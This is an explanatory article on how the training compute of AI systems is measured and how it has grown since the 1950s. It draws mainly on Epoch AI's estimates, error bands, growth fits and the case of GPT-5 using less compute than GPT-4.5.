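# Training compute in AI since 1956 and the underestimation of exponential growth

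## What is training compute, and how is it measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers use it to compare systems as different as the small learning machines of the 1950s and the language models of the 2020s. Over that period, the training compute of notable systems grew by about 20 orders of magnitude, slowly until about 2010 and much faster since. This growth is exponential, and people are often said to systematically underestimate exponential growth. Testing that claim means comparing what people expected with what happened, so the test is only as reliable as the measurements of training compute. Most of those measurements are estimates, and a large share come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

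### Training, running and the units

A machine-learning system contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Language models train on text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A large model repeats this for trillions of tokens. Developers call this first, general stage pre-training. In later stages, called post-training, they train the model to follow instructions and to perform better at particular skills, such as coding.

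Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed. Running the model after that is called inference, and training compute doesn't include it. A single answer takes very little computation, but a popular model produces a great many, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites an estimate that inference takes 70% to 90% of total compute.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Writers often abbreviate both as "FLOPs", which causes confusion. For instance, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) uses "FLOPs" for the total operations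 in a training run and "TFLOPs" for the trillions of operations one chip performs each second.

Training compute is also measured in larger units, such as the petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP), which Our World in Data uses. A petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at one petaFLOP per second, a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Exponential growth and the two kinds of axis

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a 5 followed by 26 zeros. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10²³ FLOP, or a hundred times as large.

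A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number in every equal stretch of time. Call the yearly growth factor *g*. After *t* years the quantity is *g*ᵗ times its starting value, and it has doubled when *g*ᵗ = 2. Solving for *t* and converting years to months gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same reasoning with 10 in place of 2 gives the time for a full order of magnitude.

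| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase | Total increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 5.7 years | about 58× |
| 2× | 12 months | 3.3 years | about 1,000× |
| 4.4× | 5.6 months | 1.6 years | about 2.7 million× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years | about 9.8 million× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10 billion× |

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth of training compute since 2010 at 4.4× a year. For frontier language models (those among the largest at their release), Epoch AI gives roughly 5× a year since 2020. The doubling times differ by only about two weeks, but after ten years the faster rate yields 3.6 times as much compute as the slower one. A small error in the growth factor can therefore cause a large error in a long-range forecast.

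Charts of such growth have either a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal additions, so the step from 0 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. If a quantity grows 5× a year and reaches the top of a linear chart 10 centimetres tall in the last year, it is at 2 centimetres the year before, 4 millimetres the year before that, and less than a millimetre in all earlier years. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The same quantity rises by the same distance each year, forming a straight line whose slope shows the growth factor.

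### Counting the operations

Developers sometimes publish a model's training compute, and Epoch AI records their figure. Otherwise somebody has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One is to count the operations using the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other is to calculate the total from the hardware used and how long it ran.

The operation count starts from a single connection in a neural network. When the model processes a token, each connection multiplies a number by a parameter and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. (Some software counts a combined multiply-and-add as one. Epoch AI counts two, because chip makers usually do so when they state the speed of their chips.) This is the forward pass. Learning also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out, layer by layer, how the error depends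 on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds four operations to the original two. The result is a rule of thumb that appears all over the literature:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developers go through the same data several times, the number of passes multiplies the result again.

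Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta disclosed so much about it. Meta released the model in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and the Llama Team pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table *Compute-intensive models*, noting that the paper states the number and that the rule of thumb reproduces it.

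The agreement among the three numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta very likely used the same rule to calculate its figure, and Epoch AI copied Meta's figure, so all three numbers may share the rule's errors.

One error in the rule of thumb arises because some parameters do hardly any arithmetic. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), described a model with 213 million parameters. Epoch AI counts 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for its forward pass, working layer by layer. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP after multiplying by three to include the backward pass. The rule of thumb gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more, because it includes about 62 million parameters in tables that translate tokens into lists of numbers. Looking up an entry in a table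 takes no multiplication. Without those parameters, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. In models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, such tables hold a tiny fraction of the parameters, so this error nearly disappears.

Another error makes the rule count too few operations. In a transformer, each token also exchanges information with the other tokens in its passage through a mechanism called attention, which takes more operations the longer the passage is, whatever the number of parameters. Meta did most of the pre-training on passages of about 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI's formula for attention layers, applied to the 126 layers and 128 attention heads of the 405B model, adds about 0.2 trillion operations per token to the 2.43 trillion that the rule counts. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, published a count for this model as part of a speed test, and it comes to about 2.65 trillion per token, in line with that sum.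 With attention included, the pre-training run comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9% above the published figure.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many specialised blocks and send each token through only a few, so the estimate for them should use only the parameters active for a given token.

### Working back from chips and hours

The hardware method ignores the design of the model altogether. It multiplies four numbers:

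training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips across the network. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs). Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with the training details of the whole model family, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, equivalent to 78 days on all 16,384 chips. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds. The peak speed of an H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format, is 989 trillion FLOP per second according to NVIDIA. Meta reports utilisation between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of the run, with 41% for the 16,384-chip set-up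 at ordinary passage lengths. So:

1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Route to an estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Meta's published figure, which Epoch AI adopts | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Operation count including attention | about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips × time × peak speed × utilisation | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

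Of the estimates here, only the hardware estimate is arguably independent, and at 41% utilisation it is 18% higher than Meta's figure. Attention plausibly explains about half of the gap. The rest could be GPU time that didn't advance training. The Llama Team lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory, among many other causes. The GPU-hours may also include some post-training. An 18% discrepancy is trivial compared with the fourfold or fivefold growth in training compute each year.

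The hardware method does not always give the higher estimate. For Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, Epoch AI's *Records* gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from GPU-hours and 8.4 × 10²³ from the operation count. When Epoch AI ran both methods on a handful of models for which it had enough detail, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

Llama is an unusually easy case. For ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, the developers disclosed only that training took "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an older NVIDIA chip. To reach an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, Epoch AI had to assume the number format, which sets the peak speed at 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%. Sometimes even the type of chip is unknown. Epoch AI then advises using the average peak speed of the chips in papers from the same year. For 32-bit arithmetic, that average rose about fortyfold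 between 2012 and 2021. Because this method requires such guesses, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when there is enough information to do so.

Neither method works for the most secretive developers, so Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves that relate compute to scores across models with known compute, then finds the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores. This method assumes that the model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as its peers do. Using these estimates as evidence that more compute brings better scores would be circular, and Epoch AI tells users of the data to exclude them from that kind of analysis.

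### Old machines and changing number formats

Early systems rarely come with hardware logs, so counting operations is usually the only way to estimate their training compute. Many older programs worked with whole numbers and performed no floating-point operations. Epoch AI counts each of their integer operations as one floating-point operation and reports both kinds in the same column.

Training compute is harder to measure for machines that predate digital training. Epoch AI's database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC), one of the first neural learning systems. SNARC was an analogue machine that worked with continuous electrical and mechanical quantities, so it executed no discrete operations to count. Epoch AI's documentation gives no separate conversion rule for analogue hardware. The natural approach is to estimate how many multiplications and additions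 a digital computer would need to imitate the machine, which is two per connection for each example it processed. Whether to multiply by a further factor of three is debatable, because that factor accounts for the backward pass of modern training, and the earliest machines learned by other rules. For a network with 1,000 connections and 10,000 training examples, the estimate is 2 × 10⁷ FLOP without the factor and 6 × 10⁷ FLOP with it. This is a large relative error, but it is less than half an order of magnitude on a scale that spans twenty.

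Number formats cause a similar problem in recent data. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits could therefore report up to twice the training compute from the same chips in the same time, although each operation uses less precise numbers. Part of the growth in FLOP comes from counting these less precise operations as equal to more precise ones.

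### How large the errors are

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record. Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude.

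The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is rated Confident. So is a typical hardware-based estimate that lacks only the utilisation, because the difference between 30% and 50% changes the result by less than a factor of two. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, falls into the next band because its developers reported training it for a week on one V100 but left out the arithmetic precision, which alone could change the result fourfold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's March 2023 model and one of the most important points on any chart of training compute, is rated Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

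At 4.4× a year, an error band of a factor of 3 corresponds to about nine months of growth, a factor of 10 to about a year and a half, and a factor of 31 to a little over two years and three months. Errors of this size hardly matter for the long-run trend, as long as they fall on both sides and partly cancel. But they can obscure the answer to a narrower question, such as whether growth slowed from one year to the next, and the problem is worse if the developers using the most compute also disclose the least. Errors that affect all the estimates in a period alike don't average out. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which presented the first version of the dataset, often assumed a utilisation of 10% where no information was available. If the true share was 30%, those estimates were too low by a factor of three.

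### What the number leaves out

Training compute, as Epoch AI and most others record it, covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. This is mostly because researchers seldom report how much compute they used before that run, so Epoch AI could not have compiled totals for whole projects. Its guide to estimation advises against counting the trial versions that researchers train while they settle on a design. Failed and abandoned runs are also excluded.

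Meta's account of Llama 3 describes some of the experiments that are left out when only the main training run is counted. Before that run, the Llama Team trained a series of small models, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, to work out the best size for the flagship. A hundred runs at the top of that range would use less than 3% of the flagship's compute. The team also trained models on different mixtures of data, trained a larger one on the candidate mixture, and tested small datasets on half-trained copies of its 8-billion-parameter model. Nobody outside Meta can calculate how much compute all these experiments used.

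The figure also leaves out compute used to train other models that contributed. Meta had its previous model, Llama 2, judge the quality of web documents and label pages that contained code or mathematical reasoning, then used those labels to train the filters that selected the new training data. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP figure includes none of the compute used to train Llama 2. The omission is larger for the smaller Llama 3 models. By the rule of thumb, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That excludes the compute for the 405B model, some fifty times as much, which Meta used to improve the smaller models in post-training.

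It is unclear whether post-training counts toward training compute. Epoch AI defines its main column as pre-training plus fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but in its estimation guide it puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. For Llama 3.1 405B, it records only Meta's pre-training figure.

These omissions don't distort the growth rate if unrecorded compute stays in proportion to recorded compute. If a developer always uses as much compute for experiments as for the final run, its total is twice the recorded figure every year and grows by the same factor. But if developers shift compute from pre-training to experiments, post-training or producing training data, the recorded figures will understate how fast their total use of compute has grown.

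### Which systems count

Epoch AI's database began with the 2022 study of training compute, which covered just over 120 systems. It holds 3,731 models by the latest count in Epoch AI's documentation, and 1,429 of them have a figure for training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs reliable documentation and a learning component to qualify, and someone must have trained it, which rules out purely theoretical designs, even influential ones.

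Long-run charts normally use a subset, the notable systems, of which there are 1,128. A model is notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations (the Epoch AI page that introduces the database still gives an older threshold of 1,000)
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
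- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or other convincing evidence that it led its field
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute. The database has two further subsets, large-scale models and frontier models. Large-scale models are those above a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Frontier models are those that were near the top by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI defines this cut-off inconsistently, as the top 10 in its overview of the dataset and the top 5 in its list of data fields.

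These rules affect the measured trend. A model can qualify as notable on cost alone, and the cost threshold rises as the most expensive model gets more expensive. So the recent part of the sample leans towards large training runs, which would tend to make growth look somewhat faster than it was for machine learning as a whole. A cheap model can still qualify through citations, users or a benchmark record, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

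Coverage is also very uneven over time. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010, about three or four a year over six decades, and 3,306 from 2010 onward. Epoch AI calls its coverage most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for 2010 to 2018, and quite sparse before that. The entries from before 2010 come mainly from textbooks and reviews, so the early systems on the chart are the ones that later authors chose to mention.

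## How has training compute grown since 1956?

Histories of AI usually begin in the summer of 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised a workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal for it introduced the name "artificial intelligence". Epoch AI lists no system from that year. The nearest systems with a training compute estimate are Theseus, which Shannon built in 1950, and the Mark I Perceptron of 1957.

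Theseus was a robotic mouse that used simple relay circuits to remember its way through a maze. Each wall it bumped into counts as one data point, and Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts the total at 40. Epoch AI also gives Theseus's training compute as 40 FLOP, though the unit is loose here because relays open and close and don't do decimal arithmetic.

The total growth depends heavily on which system is counted first. Training compute grew by 25 orders of magnitude from Theseus to Grok 4, but by just under 21 from the Perceptron to Grok 4. The figure of about 20 orders of magnitude since the 1950s therefore holds only if Theseus is excluded, which seems reasonable because Theseus had little in common with later systems.

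### From Theseus to Grok 4

The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for twelve systems. The last column shows how long one NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, would need to do the same amount of computation at full capacity. Our World in Data calculates that the card would complete about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at that rate.

| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 3090 |
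|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | finding a way through a maze | 40 | a trillionth of a second |
| Mark I Perceptron | 1957 | telling simple images apart | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 20 nanoseconds |
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | playing checkers (draughts) | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 12 microseconds |
| NetTalk | 1987 | pronouncing written English | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.8 milliseconds |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | playing backgammon | 1.8 × 10¹³ | half a second |
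| LeNet-5 | 1998 | reading handwritten digits | 2.8 × 10¹² | 0.08 seconds |
| AlexNet | 2012 | classifying photographs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 hours |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | playing Go | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | producing text | 3.1 × 10²³ | 280 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | producing text, reading images | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 years |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | as GPT-4 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 320,000 years |
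| Grok 4 | 2025 | as GPT-4, and speech | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 450,000 years |

The early part of the series is very uneven. A 1960 perceptron from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, which built the Mark I, took 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP to train, and no system with an estimate exceeded that until NetTalk, 27 years later. Some of this plateau may be due to sparse records, since Epoch AI has only one estimate for the 1970s, for a network called the Cognitron.

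After NetTalk, the record for training compute rose much faster, doubling about every nine months. By June 2007 it had reached 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for a language model trained on 1,500 processors. This suggests that growth before 2010 was not uniformly slow. But record-holders aren't typical, and this model used far more compute than most systems of its time. All the 2009 systems with an estimate took less than 10¹⁶ FLOP.

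The 2007 model also used about three times as much compute as AlexNet, the University of Toronto's image classifier, so AlexNet didn't set a record for training compute. People often date the rise of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) from AlexNet's success in 2012.

Comparing individual systems after 2012 also gives erratic growth rates. Training compute grew about 12× a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It then grew 3.2× a year to GPT-3, 4.5× a year to GPT-4, and 3.9× a year to Grok 4. To get a steadier figure, researchers fit a line through many systems.

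### The 2022 study and its three eras

The best-known attempt to measure this growth is Epoch AI's 2022 study, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. They gathered 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against date, so the slope of each line gives a growth rate. To estimate the uncertainty in the slopes, they repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for measurement error.

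| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

The researchers called these the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. In the earliest one, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth then sped up to a doubling about every six months. (OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 systems had arrived at 3.4 months, and the 2022 data give 3.7 months for nearly the same dates.)

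The proposed Large-Scale Era runs alongside the Deep Learning Era. On this account, large companies began in late 2015 to train a separate class of systems, starting with AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other systems of the same year. Training compute for those other systems continued to follow the existing trend.

Some of the study's summary figures are less precise than the fits behind them. For the period before 2010, the fitted doubling time is 21.3 months, but the abstract gives "roughly every 20 months" and the conclusion gives 18 months. All three figures lie inside the interval, which is wide because it is based on 19 systems. The discrepancy is larger in Epoch AI's web summary of the study, which states that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Doubling every 5.7 months for 12 years gives a factor of about 40 million. The larger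 number presumably compares small systems from 2010 with the largest from 2022, so it includes the gap between ordinary systems and the largest ones as well as growth over time.

### How firm the breaks are

The speed-up around 2010 is well supported, because the intervals for the doubling time before and after it, 17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months, are far apart. The date of the speed-up is much less certain. Epoch AI found no jump in the data, and starting the fast period in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

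The researchers preferred 2010 for historical reasons. Some people were training image-recognition networks on graphics chips by 2006, and some networks were about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. Speech-recognition researchers had also largely accepted deep learning before AlexNet won its competition in September 2012. The fast rise in the record between 1987 and 2007 is another reason to doubt a sharp turning point. Growth may have accelerated over a couple of decades, but it's hard to tell with so few early systems.

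The evidence for the Large-Scale Era is weaker, as the researchers acknowledged. They picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. They named 13 systems that could reasonably have been classified either way.

Lowering the threshold enlarged the large-scale group from 20 systems to 26 and then 32, and lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6, so the estimated growth rate doesn't depend much on the threshold. But this doesn't establish that there were two classes of system, because a threshold would split any set of points in two. At the fitted rates, regular-scale systems would also close a gap of two to three orders of magnitude in seven to eleven years, so the two trends couldn't have stayed separate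 for long.

The apparent slowdown among the largest systems depends heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of AlphaGo from 2017. In a separate analysis of record-setting systems only, the record for training compute doubled about once a year after 2015 when these two were included, but grew about as fast as it had between 2010 and 2015 when they were left out.

The estimates for these systems have since changed greatly. The 2022 study cites a calculation by the researcher Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 300 times less and puts it below AlphaGo Lee. The most likely explanation is that the newer figure leaves out the simulated games that produced the training data, which had accounted for most of the compute.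 The revision is ten times larger than the widest error band Epoch AI uses for its estimates.

The start of the Large-Scale Era also now looks less abrupt. Epoch AI's current table lists SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the first version of AlphaGo, which appeared ten months later.

The trend may have changed again around 2018. In 2024 Epoch AI re-examined it with three times as many compute estimates. It compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: a change in the growth rate, a sudden jump, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. It scored each model on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for complexity.

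For notable systems as a whole, no alternative was reliably better than a simple exponential. For instance, a change in the growth rate did better in 42% of resamples. For frontier models (here, the top 10), it did better in every resample. Growth at the frontier slowed after 2018 to 4.2× a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded, or 3.3× with them included. The frontier slowdown seems fairly secure, but it could have begun anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had used up the slack in their existing hardware, though it says it isn't confident in this.

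### Why newer fits disagree

Later fits mostly agree on growth of 4× to 5× a year, but some subsets of the data give quite different numbers.

| Systems | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable systems | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable systems, later regression | from 2010 | 4.7× | 4.3 to 5.2 |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
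| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Frontier language models, latest estimate | from 2020 | 5× | 4 to 6 |

Epoch AI gives the 4.7× figure on the same page as its better-known headline figure of 4.4× and doesn't explain the difference. One of the two may date from an earlier version of the database, and 4.4× is within the interval for 4.7×. Over fifteen and a half years, though, the higher rate gives 2.8 times as much growth as the lower one.

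The regression behind the 4.7× figure covers 428 systems and has an R² of 0.60, so release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. The rest is variation among systems of about the same age. In June 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published FGN, an earth-science model that took 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Grok 4 came out less than a month later and took about 50,000 times as much. The interval around 4.7× is narrow despite this scatter because the regression covers so many systems. It doesn't account for errors that all the estimates share, or for the way Epoch AI chooses systems.

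Language models have the steepest trend because they started low and caught up. The original transformer took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in June 2017, when AlphaGo Lee, at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, was already more than a year old. Less than three years later, GPT-3 used more training compute than any other model, about 42,000 times as much as the transformer but only 160 times as much as AlphaGo Lee. A trend line through language models alone therefore includes this catching up as well as the general growth. Epoch AI found that compute growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year once they reached the frontier around mid-2020.

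The choice of starting date exaggerates this effect somewhat. GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, was also a language model, and it took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, more than any other system from that year in Epoch AI's table. The 9.5× fit excludes GNMT because the fit begins nine months later. Epoch AI chose that starting date because it considered its earlier data on language models too scarce.

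Over the full period since 2010, training compute grew faster for frontier models than for notable systems, because the frontier trend includes the burst of growth before 2018. After the slowdown, compute for frontier models grew at almost the same rate as for the rest. Epoch AI found similar trends for individual companies, with growth of 5× a year for OpenAI's top models, 5× for Google DeepMind's and 7× for Meta's.

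Epoch AI checked the growth rate of 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection put the largest training run at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵. It put the largest run at 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, because the data behind the growth rates included both models. With only the data from before GPT-3, the same method gives anything from 3× to 7× a year.

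Grok 4 is a better test because it appeared 14 months after the data ended. The same projection puts the largest training run in July 2025 between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, towards the lower end of that range.

### Two halves of the total

With a growth rate for each period, it's possible to see where the 20 orders of magnitude came from. The slow period, from 1956 to 2010, lasted 54 years, or 648 months. At one doubling every 20 months, that is 32.4 doublings. Each doubling is 0.301 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so:

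32.4 × 0.301 ≈ 9.8 orders of magnitude

The fast period, from the start of 2010 to Grok 4 in July 2025, lasted about 15.5 years. At 4.4× a year, each year adds 0.643 of an order of magnitude, so:

15.5 × 0.643 ≈ 10.0 orders of magnitude

Training compute grew by 19.8 orders of magnitude between 1956 and July 2025. About half of that growth came after 2010, in less than a third of the time the first half took. From 2010 to July 2025, training compute grew 4.4× a year, or more than 9 billion-fold in total. If it had kept doubling every 20 months, it would have grown about 630-fold over the same period.

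The sum describes the trend for typical notable systems, and the increase in training compute from the Perceptron to Grok 4 is about one order of magnitude larger. Some gap is expected because Grok 4 was the largest system of its time, much larger than a typical notable system.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was an exception. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although the exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

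The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found new post-training techniques, which produced reasoning models. With these techniques, a developer could gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pre-training compute, and because post-training used so little compute, tripling it added very little to the total.

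Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute by using new post-training techniques, but applying them to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced an even better model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to do this. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a larger model, and high-quality data that OpenAI would have had to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early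 as November 2023. Epoch AI's explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside OpenAI.

GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Growth of 5× a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-4.5, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.6 times as much as GPT-4. The 5× trend still held because it is based on the largest models, which by 2025 were often not the best ones.

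Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, which rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be short-lived. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training at that point would add as much compute as the whole budget so far, so it would no longer be a low-compute substitute for a bigger run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, but said a shortage of good training data could prevent this.

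### How little is known about 2026

That prediction is still untested. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of the training compute for it or any other closed model from 2026. The latest entry in Epoch AI's table of notable systems is from September 2025. In 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

The most recent figure for the trend may not reflect 2026 either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020. It also shows the trend among the top five models rising about 10,000-fold over that time. At 5× a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years, which fits data that run from early 2020 to late 2025.

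Even the part of the trend up to 2025 depends on very few systems. In the table, only GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest run grew 4.2× a year. Without the two Grok models, the largest run would be GPT-4.5, and the rate would be 3.9×. Without GPT-4.5 as well, it would be Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rate would be 2.9×. These are crude comparisons of two points each, but they show how much the recent trend would change if Epoch AI had overestimated a handful of runs, or if xAI had disclosed less.

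Missing estimates could just as easily hide growth. Epoch AI surveyed models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not directly estimate the training compute of several because their developers had disclosed too little. It also extrapolated that there would be around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If that is roughly right, most of the models needed to settle the question have no estimate yet.

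The amount of hardware that companies have gives some indirect evidence of growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years, or about 4× a year. These figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, including running models for users, so they show only how much compute it could have used for training.

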